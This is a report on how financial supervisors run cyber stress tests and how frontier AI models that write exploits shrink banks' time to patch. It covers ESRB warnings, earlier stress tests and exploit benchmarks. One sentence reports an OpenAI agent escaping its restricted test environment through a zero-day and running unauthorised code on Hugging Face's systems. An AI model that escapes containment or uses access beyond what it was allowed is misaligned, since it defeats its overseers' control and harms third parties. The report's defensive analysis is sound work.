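# Stress testing and supervisory expectations for systemic cyber risk from frontier AI in the financial sector

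## Cyber stress tests, operational resilience and what frontier AI changes

In a cyber stress test, a financial supervisor assumes that an attack has succeeded or an outage has occurred, and examines how banks and payment systems respond, how quickly they recover and how far the damage spreads. It tests operational resilience, the ability to keep delivering important services through disruption or to restore them in time. The practice is recent, and the Bank of England set out the background to its programme in 2021 and ran tests in 2022 and 2024, according to its public page, *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*.

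Supervisors developed these tests when serious attacks still took scarce skill and a lot of time to prepare. Frontier AI models have changed that. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and here the term means those that can materially affect cyber attack or defence. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, responded in July 2026 with its formal *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models*. The warning includes the authorities' own stress tests, expectations and preparedness among the things these models put under strain.

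### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. Suppose an operating system that most banks run has one. Until recently, finding such a flaw took skilled specialists and a lot of work, so critical flaws in commercial software were discovered fairly rarely. A flaw that the vendor does not know about is called a zero-day, and no patch exists for it. A well-meaning finder tells the vendor privately and, by convention, keeps the flaw secret while the vendor writes a patch. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a background note to the warning, gives the usual length of this period as up to 90 days for severe flaws.

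The vendor then releases the patch and the flaw becomes public. Each bank works out how much the flaw matters on its own systems, tests the patch to check that it breaks nothing, and installs it, often in a periodic update. Attackers start work at about the same time. Often the only public information is a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack is possible in theory. Attackers still need an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to gain access or cause harm, and have to adapt it to their targets. This took human experts days or weeks. Mass exploitation, with automated attacks on everyone who had not yet patched, came later still.

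Defenders had time to respond at several points, and the period between learning of a flaw and facing attacks that use it is called the defensive time buffer. The ESRB estimates that writing a weaponised exploit takes minutes or hours with a frontier model. A patch can help attackers, because a model can compare the old program with the repaired one to see which code the vendor changed and therefore where the flaw was. Attackers can then target banks that have not installed the patch. The ESRB cites reports that current models can compress the whole sequence into much less than a day, and shorten the gap between first and mass exploitation from weeks to hours.

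A bank's exposure window is the period in which an exploit exists and the bank has not applied the fix. Remediation time runs from disclosure of the flaw until the fix works on the bank's systems. Time to exploit runs from a reference date, usually the patch's release, to the first known exploitation. If disclosure and patch release fall on the same day, the exposure window is roughly remediation time minus time to exploit. Suppose a bank needs 14 days to patch. If attackers need ten days to exploit the flaw, the bank is exposed for four, and halving its remediation time would close the window. If attackers need six hours, the bank is exposed for almost the full 14 days, and halving its remediation time would still leave it exposed for nearly seven. If attackers exploit the flaw before the patch is released, time to exploit is negative and the exposure window is longer than the remediation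 time.

Patching faster also carries risks. Banks test patches because a bad one can stop the services it was meant to protect. The ESRB cites July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and cost Fortune 500 companies alone an estimated $5 billion or more. Banks rank flaws by severity, likelihood of attack and expected impact, and deal with the worst first. This works when there are few critical flaws, but becomes harder if AI models find many, because each needs its own assessment. Meanwhile, a model may be able to chain together the lesser flaws still waiting to be patched into a serious attack.

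Defenders can use the same models, which the ESRB expects to favour them in the long run. *When machines attack*, a Financial Stability Institute paper (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), points out that an intruder with an exploit still has to choose a target, keep access and avoid detection. But the ESRB argues that attackers have the advantage in the short to medium term because they can adopt a new model the day it appears, while banks have to maintain uptime, wait for vendors and deal with old systems that were not designed for security.

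### When a cyber incident becomes systemic

Most cyber incidents in finance have hurt one institution and left the system working. The ESRB attributes this to conditions that were not guaranteed to last: attacks seldom succeeded, seldom overlapped, and cost too much to mount against the whole sector at once. Cheaper attacks erode those conditions, creating what the ESRB calls systematic risk when attackers hit many institutions independently and the general level of disruption rises, and systemic risk when the attacks together impair the financial system's services to the economy.

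An incident can cross that line by hitting many institutions at once. Banks run much the same software, so one flaw in a common product can expose many of them to attack on the same day, and a compromised supplier can pass the damage to all its customers. This is concentration risk, the risk that the failure of one provider or piece of software disrupts the many institutions that rely on it. An incident can also cross the line by hitting a single institution that nothing can replace. When a bank's app is down, its customers may have a card from another bank. But if a financial market infrastructure (a payment, clearing or settlement system on which other institutions depend) stops, banks may be unable to pay one another even though their own systems work.

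Loss of confidence can enlarge either kind of event, since people who doubt their bank is safe may move their money before they know whether the attack affected it. An attack can also cause large losses and still be local. In one of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, criminals steal from smaller banks and crypto firms, several crypto firms suffer catastrophic damage, and authorities put one bank into resolution, the official procedure for a failing bank. The ESRB still treats the attacks as local at that stage. The trouble spreads later, when customers of other small banks start moving their deposits to large ones.

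### Four kinds of test

Supervisors have four kinds of exercise at hand, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

| Exercise | Starting point | What supervisors can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stress test | A severe recession or market fall | Whether a bank's capital covers its losses and lending continues | Whether the bank can operate with its systems down |
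| Cyber stress test | A successful attack or outage | How institutions respond and recover, and how the effects spread | Whether attackers could have got in |
| Threat-led penetration test | Testers imitating real attackers on one institution's live systems | Whether its defences hold and its staff notice | What follows if many institutions fail together |
| Sector simulation exercise | A crisis that institutions and authorities act out together | Whether people share information and decide in time | Whether the technical recovery would work |

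Capital stress tests, the best-known kind, measure results in money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) lists each bank's projected impairment charges (losses on loans that borrowers may not repay) and losses on traded assets, and covers operational resilience in a separate chapter. Such figures can support the conclusion that banks would keep lending in a recession, but they have little bearing on a bank whose records of who owns what are corrupted. Capital can pay to repair the records, but it doesn't ensure that they are restored by the time customers need them.

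In its 2024 cyber stress test, the Bank of England asked firms to model the effects of hypothetical disruptions, supply data and discuss their responses in workshops. The Bank now calls the exercise the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST) and invites systemic firms to take part voluntarily and in rotation. The 2026 test covers disruption to a cloud provider and other third parties. The Bank has aligned it with SIMEX26, the UK's sector simulation exercise, so that CORST's modelling of consequences and SIMEX26's rehearsal of decisions start from similar events.

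Threat-led penetration tests, such as CBEST in the UK and TIBER-EU in the European Union, come closest to a real attack. They can show how long a particular bank takes to notice an intruder. But testers work on one institution at a time and under controls meant to prevent harm, so they can't reproduce the event that worries the ESRB most, a simultaneous failure across institutions. To study that, a supervisor has to assume a breach has occurred and examine its consequences.

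### Yardsticks and authorities

A recovery time is judged against an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption to a service that an institution or authority will accept, usually stated as a length of time. If a bank tolerates one day without outgoing payments but would need three to rebuild its payment system, it must cover the other two days by other means. Authorities can also set a tolerance for the financial system as a whole. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has one for payments and settlement, which it revised after the 2022 test.

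A supervisory expectation is what a supervisor tells institutions it will look for when judging compliance with existing rules. In the EU, the most important of those rules are in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the binding law on technology risk in finance. Expectations are better suited to threats that change within months, because a supervisor can revise them by letter, while legislators need years to change a law like DORA.

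The bodies involved have different powers. The ESRB brings together the European Central Bank (ECB), national central banks, supervisors and the European Commission. It can issue warnings but does not supervise banks. The ECB directly supervises the euro area's significant banks. In the UK, the Financial Policy Committee is responsible for identifying, monitoring and reducing systemic risks, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority supervises individual banks and insurers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis, coordinates authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international standards for banks. Under its 2021 principles, banks should identify their critical operations and map what those operations depend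 on. Neither the FSB nor the Basel Committee can compel banks to act, so national authorities have to put their standards into effect.

### From Mythos Preview to the warnings of 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable for broad public release. It gave selected organisations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI took a more open approach, releasing GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April. On 7 May it released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version more permissive towards legitimate security work, to a limited group of defenders. According to Crisanto and colleagues, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards against misuse, to everyone on 9 June.

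Three days later, a US export control directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, from users who were not US citizens. The government lifted the control on 1 July, so the ESRB's note, published on 7 July, was out of date in describing Glasswing as effectively halted. The 19-day interruption nonetheless showed European banks that a foreign government's decision can take away a defensive tool. Also in July, during an internal test with its usual safeguards relaxed, an OpenAI agent used a zero-day vulnerability to escape its restricted environment and ran unauthorised code on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models.

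Financial authorities had begun to react in the spring. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on 15 May. According to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, and its board adopted a warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. The ECB wrote to the heads of significant banks the same day. The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, markets and insurance followed with a joint statement, summarised in A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026).

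In a letter to the G20 published on 31 August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey, who is also Governor of the Bank of England, called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI (FSB, 2026). He asked institutions and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption across several firms or shared technology. In a passage quoted in CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*, he also asked them to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines.

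Opinion in the industry was less uniform. Crisanto and colleagues found that some major institutions saw a potential systemic threat, while others saw a development that their existing risk management could handle. Authorities are preparing for the possibility of a systemic threat. The Bank of England will include frontier AI in its 2027 stress test and is preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In early December, Clancy's *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (2026) reported calls for European authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

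### The ESRB's four areas

The ESRB sorts the weaknesses into four areas: time, the capability of defenders, concentration, and the capability of authorities. Each relates to something supervisors already include in their tests or their requirements for banks.

The time buffer described above has collapsed, and complex systems are hard to patch quickly without breaking them. A scenario that gives a bank weeks to prepare after it learns of a flaw now tests a favourable case. Supervisory expectations written with monthly patching in mind also reflect a favourable case.

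The second area covers how well institutions can use AI to test their own systems, and how well they can protect them, detect intruders and respond. The ESRB acknowledges that the procedures supervisors require for change management, testing and validation may slow the defence. Cost is another obstacle, particularly for small banks, because security tools, specialists and dealings with regulators cost them nearly as much as they cost large banks. A stress test confined to systemic firms would largely miss these weaker institutions.

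The ESRB includes under concentration both dependence on a few AI providers, which themselves depend on cloud companies, and dependence on open source components and other widely used software. No bank can remove these dependencies alone. A supervisor who examines banks one by one may find each well prepared to lose its provider, even though all of them plan to switch to the same alternative.

The last area concerns the authorities themselves, whose stress tests take longer than AI developers take to release more capable models. The Bank of England launched CORST26 in April 2026, the same month as Mythos Preview, and will publish its findings in summer 2027. OpenAI followed GPT-5.5-Cyber with a more capable model after 50 days. A scenario written at the start of a stress test can easily understate what attackers are able to do by the time the findings are published.

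The ESRB acknowledges in its note that it based this assessment on limited data about how frontier models perform in real attacks, and "severe" is its board's judgement. The direction of change is well supported, but its size is much less certain. The warning contains no patching deadline, test scenario or estimate of how many days or hours a bank has left, so bank supervisors have to supply them.

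## What earlier cyber stress tests assumed and found

Supervisors can draw on earlier cyber stress tests when setting scenarios and deadlines. There have been few, and authorities have published little about them because a full account of where banks struggled would also help attackers. *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* (Baudino, 2026) compares three tests that authorities have described in some detail, run by the ECB, the Bank of England and the Danish Financial Supervisory Authority. None had a pass mark.

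The ECB supervises individual banks, so it tested many of them separately and looked for weaknesses in each. The Bank of England wanted to learn about the effect on the financial system, so it needed fewer firms, all active in the same market, and a way to combine their answers. The choice between these designs also determines whether a bank may assume that everyone else is working normally.

### The ECB's test of 109 banks

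The ECB ran its cyber resilience stress test from January to July 2024 on 109 banks, nearly all of those it supervises directly. In the scenario, an attack got past every preventive measure and severely affected the databases of each bank's core systems.

All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents as evidence. They had to show that they could activate their crisis plans, work out which services the attack would affect, and tell customers, suppliers and the police. They also needed workarounds until their systems came back. Finally, they had to show that they could recover by restoring backed-up data and coordinating with their critical technology providers.

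The ECB required 28 banks, chosen to cover different business models and countries, to carry out an actual IT recovery test and provide evidence that it had worked. Supervisors also visited these banks on site. For the other 81 banks, about three quarters of the total, supervisors judged the recovery from documents. Only an attempt can show whether a backup loads and how long it takes to rebuild a database, even if a bank's plan allows one day. Baudino also warns that banks may tend to report by default that they would meet their own recovery targets, so authorities need to be able to challenge the answers.

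The ECB (2024) found that banks had response and recovery frameworks but still had areas to improve. Anneli Tuominen, an ECB supervisor quoted in Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement*, called these frameworks "high-level". The ECB wanted banks to plan for a wide enough range of scenarios, meet their own recovery objectives, properly assess their dependence on critical providers and adequately estimate their losses. It published no recovery times and no results for individual banks. It gave each bank private feedback and used the findings in its annual assessment of the bank's risks, but the findings did not affect the extra capital that the ECB advises the bank to hold.

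Announcing the test nevertheless raised cyber security investment by around 45% across the sector, according to *Disciplining digital risk* by Abidi, Gambacorta, Kok and colleagues (2026), which followed the 109 banks from 2019 to 2024. The paper first identified "laggards", banks that invested less than their cyber risk and finances would predict. According to Baudino, these banks increased their investment by significantly more than the others. Banks under less scrutiny showed no significant change, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026). This is good evidence that supervisors can influence budgets by testing, but weaker evidence about resilience, since a bank can spend more on security and still take as long as before to rebuild a database.

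The ECB's test is limited in a way that matters a great deal for frontier AI, because each bank assumes that the attack has hit only that bank. Baudino classes this kind of test as firm-focused. Each bank can count on its counterparties working normally and its suppliers having no other customers in trouble. This kept a test of 109 banks manageable, but satisfactory results from all of them would not show that the euro area as a whole could cope. To help fill this gap, the central banks of Portugal and Slovenia each added a system-wide analysis of their own country to the ECB's exercise.

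### CST22: wrong payees at two firms

The Bank of England's 2022 test, CST22, concerned a retail payment system. The Bank invited systemic firms and some smaller ones to take part voluntarily. The test was a desktop exercise, so firms worked out how they would respond but did not touch their live systems.

In the 2022 scenario, an attacker with help from a malicious insider changes payee data at two firms at the same time, so payments go to the wrong people. The firms detect and confirm the attack outside business hours. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) explains that the Bank did not examine the controls that might have prevented or detected the attack, and did not base the scenario on intelligence about real threats. Firms could adapt the scenario to their own business as long as they kept it equally severe.

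Unlike an outage, an attack on data integrity leaves the payment system running. The bank must then choose between letting it run, which risks misdirecting more money, and stopping it, which prevents wages and rent from arriving. To restart safely, the bank needs a reliable record of payees, but its own may be corrupted. Breeden and Mackinnon concluded that financial market infrastructures would probably be key suppliers of clean data. They urged infrastructures to prepare for this role and banks to practise receiving the data. They also recommended looking for other reliable sources.

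They found that banks could lessen the damage by rerouting payments through another payment system, if the banks had tested this at scale and the other system had enough spare capacity. Where payments still failed, emergency cash or larger overdrafts could help customers cope. An industry committee might be unable to decide quickly enough, particularly at night, so firms should agree in advance who may decide for it, and should have messages to the public already drafted.

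The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had wanted payments to arrive by the end of the day they were due. CST22 supported its view that a rushed recovery would sometimes do more harm than a late one, and indicated that a bank might be unable to restore its service until a third party had recovered. The committee changed its impact tolerance to allow for both.

### CST24: trades that do not settle

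The Bank's 2024 test turned to wholesale markets, where financial institutions trade with one another. The simulated attack corrupted the data used in settlement, the step in which securities and money change hands. Participants included universal and specialist banks, along with representatives of insurers and building societies, who took part as customers of the disrupted services. A financial market infrastructure joined the workshops. Each firm also wrote a report that its board reviewed, as Baudino describes.

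The Bank varied the scenario three ways: a suspected cyber attack, a confirmed one and a longer one. Confirmation matters because other firms are more likely to disconnect from the victim once they know an attack has taken place, and reconnecting then takes longer.

Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025), in *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, judged the participants mature in modelling scenarios and in response and recovery, but found that most did not have a mature understanding of how their own decisions could destabilise the system. Some chose to process no transactions during the disruption. One reason was that manual processing would make it harder to reconcile the records afterwards. Another was that they believed the Financial Conduct Authority's rules on treating customers fairly barred them from prioritising some customers' payments. The regulator replied that firms should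 consider prioritising the payments that matter most to financial stability, and that processing payments rigidly in order of arrival was more likely to break the rules. The finding was useful because this misreading of the rules would have stopped workarounds that were technically possible.

Customers whose trades failed to settle did not receive cash they had planned to use elsewhere, which left a shortage that capital could not fix. Their banks could lend to them, but knew too little about the customers' funding to say whether they could meet the demand for loans in a longer incident.

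Disconnection caused the hardest conflict, because a firm that cuts its links to an infected institution protects itself and others but disables any workaround that depends on those links. Participants acknowledged that the time needed to get outside assurance before reconnecting might exceed both their own impact tolerances and the Financial Policy Committee's. A bank might therefore repair its systems in time and still be unable to do business, because others were waiting for proof that it was no longer infected.

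### CORST26 and the sector simulations

The current test, CORST26, examines the failure of a cloud provider and other third parties. The Bank of England approved its objectives for the new series in July 2025, nine months before Mythos Preview. The Bank says it decided to look beyond payments and settlement, and to invite institutions it does not regulate as observers and advisers. Cloud companies could supply expertise that banks lack on how cloud services fail and restart. The Bank has not published scenario details such as how long the cloud is down or how many providers fail.

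*Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026) reports that customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut were among those who had problems during an outage on 20 October 2026. The technology adviser Mark Neely traced the outage to a power event in a single London availability zone, a part of the cloud that is meant to fail independently of the others. *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026) notes that Revolut's app and cards were still partly degraded at 5pm, and that its competitor Monzo had built a completely separate backup bank for such an event. No attacker was involved and the provider could concentrate on the repair, so a cyber attack on the same provider could well be worse.

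The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a partnership between the authorities and the industry, develops and runs a series of sector simulations. The latest, SIMEX26, is aligned with CORST26. SIMEX 24 rehearsed an infrastructure failure so serious that the whole sector would have to shut down and restart, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024). The Bank's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019) describes the 2018 round, which simulated a prolonged and broad cyber attack in real time on 9 November. Afterwards, participants worked more slowly through a second problem, a long outage at a global systemically important bank.

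The 29 firms and infrastructures in the Bank of England's 2018 cyber simulation exercise differed widely over when they would suspend services, which could seriously affect the rest of the market (Financial Institutions News, *BoE reports on 2018 cyber simulation exercise*, 2019). In CST24, six years later, firms were still working out when to disconnect. That suggests a problem of incentives as much as of knowledge, because a firm that disconnects early protects itself while its counterparties bear much of the disruption.

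### Denmark, Australia and the United States

The Danish test of 2024 used a severe scenario. Four banks took part, along with three data centres on which the country's banking depends. In the first phase, customers saw incorrect amounts entering and leaving their accounts, and the banks had to find out why. In the second, an attack hit a third-party provider of critical IT operations. The provider needed about a week to restore the systems, so key functions at the affected banks were unavailable for at least seven days. The authority did not let the banks assume that they could restore the systems themselves.

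Because the Danish banks could not assume that their own technicians would succeed, they had to explain how they would serve customers for a week without their normal systems, rather than describe a quick recovery and say little about the days before it. According to Baudino, the lessons the authority published included that firms should make conservative assumptions about recovery time and that the effects of a disruption build up over time. A test that ends after a day or two would miss the later effects. Denmark has since run a second test, with the central bank, to examine how the whole sector would cope and how affected firms would work together on live decisions.

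Outside Europe, authorities have published much less. The Reserve Bank of Australia reported in 2024 that it had conducted a cyber attack exercise on the country's high-value payments system, which banks use to make large payments to one another. Like SIMEX 24, the exercise focused on shared infrastructure rather than the databases of separate banks. The G7 countries, which include the United States, Japan and Canada, also hold regular exercises on how their authorities would communicate and coordinate in a cross-border incident. These exercises cover the authorities' own role, which the ECB's test did not.

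US regulators instead tend to focus on governance and third-party risk, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. They also use tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a crisis, and the Treasury has co-hosted some for small banks. American Banker found that US reports on cyber risk reach more general conclusions than British authorities draw from their tests. A US examiner may know a bank's arrangements well, and a tabletop exercise can reach small banks that the ECB and the Bank of England largely leave out. Neither method provides evidence of an actual recovery, which the ECB obtained from its 28 banks.

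### The assumptions behind the scenarios

Authorities can make a successful attack mild or severe by choosing the conditions attached to it. The published accounts do not specify several of these conditions, so a supervisor has to set them before reusing a scenario.

| Condition | ECB 2024 | CST22 | CST24 | Denmark 2024 | With frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the disruption | Not published | Not published | A basic and a longer version | At least seven days | A short disruption is a less safe assumption |
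| Institutions hit | Each bank as if alone | Two at once | Providers of wholesale services, with effects on customers | Banks that depend on one provider | A single victim is a much less safe assumption |
| Clean backup | Banks restore backed-up data, and 28 prove it | Infrastructures probably supply clean data | Not published | Banks cannot restore the systems themselves | Still reasonable if the copy is separate and tested |
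| Patch | Not published | No software flaw specified, an insider helps | Not published | Provider has a solution in about a week | A prompt patch is a less safe assumption |
| Help from providers | Each bank coordinates with its own | Infrastructures help with data | Third parties confirm that reconnecting is safe | One provider repairs the service | Help for everyone at once is a less safe assumption |
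| Second attack | None published | None published | None published | The crisis worsens in a second phase | A quiet recovery is a less safe assumption |

Of the assumptions in these tests, frontier AI most affects the number of victims. The ECB's assumption of a single victim was reasonable when attackers needed scarce experts for each target, but it is much less reasonable when a model can write the exploit. CST22 had two victims, but the attacker needed an insider, and it is hard to find insiders at many firms. The Danish design is closer to the present concern because one provider's failure affected several banks, although a flaw in widely used software could also affect banks that don't share a provider.

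Providers' ability to help depends on that number. Suppose 20 banks need the same specialist firm to certify that their systems are clean. If the firm can handle three banks at a time and each takes a week, the last two wait six weeks for it to start. Tested alone, each bank could truthfully have answered that it would need one week. Banks may also have to compete for cloud engineers and replacement hardware. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) now describes heavy reliance on a small cluster of providers as amplifying operational risk.

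The assumption that a bank will have a clean backup holds up best. A faster exploit does not corrupt a copy that the attacker can't reach, and an intruder who strikes within hours of getting in may have had less time to tamper with older copies. The 28 actual recovery tests therefore remain useful evidence about those banks. But a restored system can still contain the flaw that let the attacker in. If no patch exists, the bank must block that route another way or keep the system offline, and its recovery time then depends on the software vendor as well as its own technicians. Mackinnon and Benjamin suggest that test designers may also need to assume the first backup fails, since a test may otherwise teach firms little.

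Many lessons about people and money from the earlier tests apply whatever technology the attacker uses. A bank still has to decide which payments to make first, what to tell customers and how much to lend to firms whose trades have not settled.

### Does it matter how fast the attack came?

There is a good argument that supervisors need to change little. The tests start from a successful attack, and a bank has to rebuild the same corrupted database whether the attacker spent six weeks or six hours on the exploit. Baudino makes the broader point that supervisors can also learn from such tests about a power cut, a faulty software update or even the unexpected loss of a banking licence. If the method works regardless of what caused the disruption, it should also work regardless of how quickly the attacker worked. On this view, frontier AI is a reason to run the existing tests more often, because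 the attack they assume has become more likely.

The argument is largely right about one bank's technical recovery. It fails when a supervisor uses the result to judge the sector, because attackers' speed affects how many banks are in trouble at once. For example, 20 banks might run the same product and finish patching at evenly spaced times over 14 days. If attackers need ten days to exploit the flaw, about six banks are still unpatched when the attacks begin. If they need six hours, nearly all 20 are. Attackers would hit only some of the unpatched banks, but a test designed around one or two victims still fits the first case much better than the second.

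Speed also affects how often attacks come, and so how likely a bank is to be hit again while it is still recovering. Suppose recovery takes seven days and serious incidents occur independently of one another. If a bank has one incident every two years on average, the chance of another during recovery is about 1%. At one a month, it is about 20%. The monthly rate is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that banks face anything like it. At any given rate, though, the real chance could be higher than this calculation gives, because attackers may prefer a bank whose staff are exhausted and whose normal controls are suspended.

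A flaw that threatens every firm at once also makes decisions harder, because each firm has to decide whether to shut down a service before it knows if it has been attacked. Firms in CST22 already had trouble with a committee that might not be able to meet at night, and participants in CST24 needed time to establish whether it was safe to reconnect. UK Finance, the British industry's trade body, points out that even a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms. It reports that the Bank of England is considering scenarios with simultaneous disruption at several firms and less time to respond.

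## Measuring how much time defenders have

A supervisor who wants a scenario that gives banks less time to respond has to choose how long attackers take to start using a flaw after the vendor releases the patch. A delay of two months would reveal little, because most competent banks will have patched by then. But if attackers strike every bank within minutes, the banks can fairly object that nobody has seen such an attack.

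### Calculating the exposure window

A supervisor can calculate a bank's exposure window with a formula that never gives less than zero:

*exposure window = max(0, remediation time − time to exploit)*

The time attackers take to exploit a vulnerability and the time a bank takes to fix it have to be measured from the same date. The release of the patch is the most practical choice, because the main published figures on attackers' speed use it. A bank's records may start later. If a bank reports 14 days but began counting when its staff opened a ticket, five days after the release, its remediation time measured from the release is 19 days.

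The table applies the formula to a bank with a 30-day patch cycle. It assumes the worst case, in which a patch comes out just after the bank finishes a round of updates. The last two columns show the results if the bank cut its remediation time to 15 days or three days.

| First exploitation | Exposure, 30-day remediation | Exposure, 15-day remediation | Exposure, 3-day remediation |
|---|---|---|---|
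| 63 days after the patch | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| 12 hours after the patch | 29.5 days | 14.5 days | 2.5 days |
| 7 days before the patch | 37 days | 22 days | 10 days |

When exploits appeared 63 days after a patch, a bank that patched monthly had 33 days to spare, so monthly patching was a reasonable policy. If attackers start exploiting a flaw a week before the patch is released, even a bank that installs it immediately is exposed for seven days. Until the patch is out, the bank can only limit the risk in other ways, such as taking the affected system off the internet or catching the intruder.

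The ESRB uses the term "unpatchable time windows" for periods when attackers can exploit a flaw before an institution can test and install the patch. If attackers can exploit a flaw after 12 hours and a bank needs at least three days to patch its payment system, the window lasts at least two and a half days.

Averaging the time to exploit across flaws can hide most of a bank's exposure. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw seven days before its patch and another 63 days after. The average time to exploit is 28 days, so the formula gives a bank with a 30-day patch cycle an exposure of two days. But the bank is exposed to the first flaw for 37 days and to the second not at all, an average of 18.5 days. A supervisor should therefore calculate the window for each flaw before averaging, or test several separate settings.

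The remediation period for a service ends when the last server supporting it is patched. A bank may patch 95% of its servers in three days and the rest a month later. If one of the late servers supports payments, the remediation time for payments is a month.

### Google's record of real attacks

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measures time to exploit by comparing the date attackers first used a flaw with the date of its patch. The average was 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*. Information Security Buzz also reports an average of 44 days for the period between 2018–19 and 2021–22. The latest figure, from Google's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), is an estimated mean of minus seven days, which means that exploitation came on average a week before the patch.

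The series covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum (matthewnichols, 2024), counts 138 of them for 2023. Attackers exploited 97 as zero-days and the other 41 only after a patch was released. Those 41 were most likely to be exploited within a month of the patch, and nearly all were exploited within six months, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. If the five-day average covers all 138 flaws, the 41 must have averaged at least 17 days, because the zero-days can only have lowered the average. Banks that had a patch to install in 2023 therefore often had more time than the five-day average suggests.

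Part of the fall in the average from 32 days to five also reflects a larger share of zero-days, which rose from 62% in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023, according to Information Security Buzz. If each zero-day counts as zero days, that shift alone would have reduced the average to about 25. The rest of the fall must have come from faster exploitation after patches, or from zero-days that attackers used well before the patch.

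The dates are uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, an article on the same data, reports that victims often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter. It describes the results as conservative for this reason. Attackers may well have started earlier than anyone recorded.

The figure of minus seven days should not be read as an effect of frontier AI. It comes from investigations in 2025, before Mythos Preview, and Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. He discusses the figure alongside espionage groups that use zero-days to attack routers and similar devices. In a separate report on the second half of 2025, Google Cloud found that the gap between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk from weeks to days, and attributed this partly to attackers using AI to probe for unpatched applications. The two accounts differ on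 how much AI had contributed, but both indicate that defenders already had little time before the current models appeared.

Defenders also have limited time after an attacker gets in. Crisanto and colleagues cite the security firm CrowdStrike's estimate that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to others. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to other groups. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, rising to 122 days in espionage and North Korean IT worker cases. A bank could therefore lose control of a system within an hour, or fail to detect a spy in it for months.

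### How quickly organisations patch

Remediation time, the other half of the formula, has been getting worse. Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency classed as critical in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Remediation time for the other 74% can't be measured yet because those repairs aren't complete. These figures cover organisations of all kinds, and banks may do better, so a supervisor should collect the banks' own numbers before choosing a setting.

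Verizon also found that exploited flaws were, for the first time, the most common way into an organisation, at 31% of breaches against 13% for stolen credentials. Mandiant's figure is almost the same, at 32%, although exploits have ranked first in its investigations for six years. In both datasets, about two thirds of intrusions start some other way. A bank that patched every flaw immediately would still face attackers who use a stolen password or a convincing phone call to the help desk, and the exposure window does not measure that risk.

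Remediation time also depends on how many flaws arrive. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the count for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. Suppose a bank can assess and patch ten critical flaws a week. It keeps up when eight arrive each week, but if arrivals double to 16, the backlog grows by six a week and reaches 60 after ten weeks. A flaw that then joins the back of the queue waits six weeks before anyone starts on it, even though staff are working as fast as before. A supervisor who asks only for last year's average remediation time would miss this delay.

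### What AI models can do in tests

Records of real attacks are always somewhat out of date. Tests of AI models are more current but less representative of conditions in a bank.

ExploitGym tests whether an AI agent can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, using 898 cases drawn from real vulnerabilities. The agent receives evidence that the flaw exists and must produce a concrete effect, such as running unauthorised code. Crisanto and colleagues reproduce results in which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 15 cases, GPT-5.4 in 54, GPT-5.5 in 120 and Mythos Preview in 157, or 17%. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, reached 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

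The model's score depends heavily on which flaws are tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives its score on a similar test, ExploitBench, as 100%, but noze puts it at 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The 39% figure is the better guide for a bank dealing with a patch released this morning, because the flaws it faces are also new. Even at 39%, if a vendor repairs five such flaws in one update and the model's chances on each are independent, the model would produce at least one exploit about 92% of the time.

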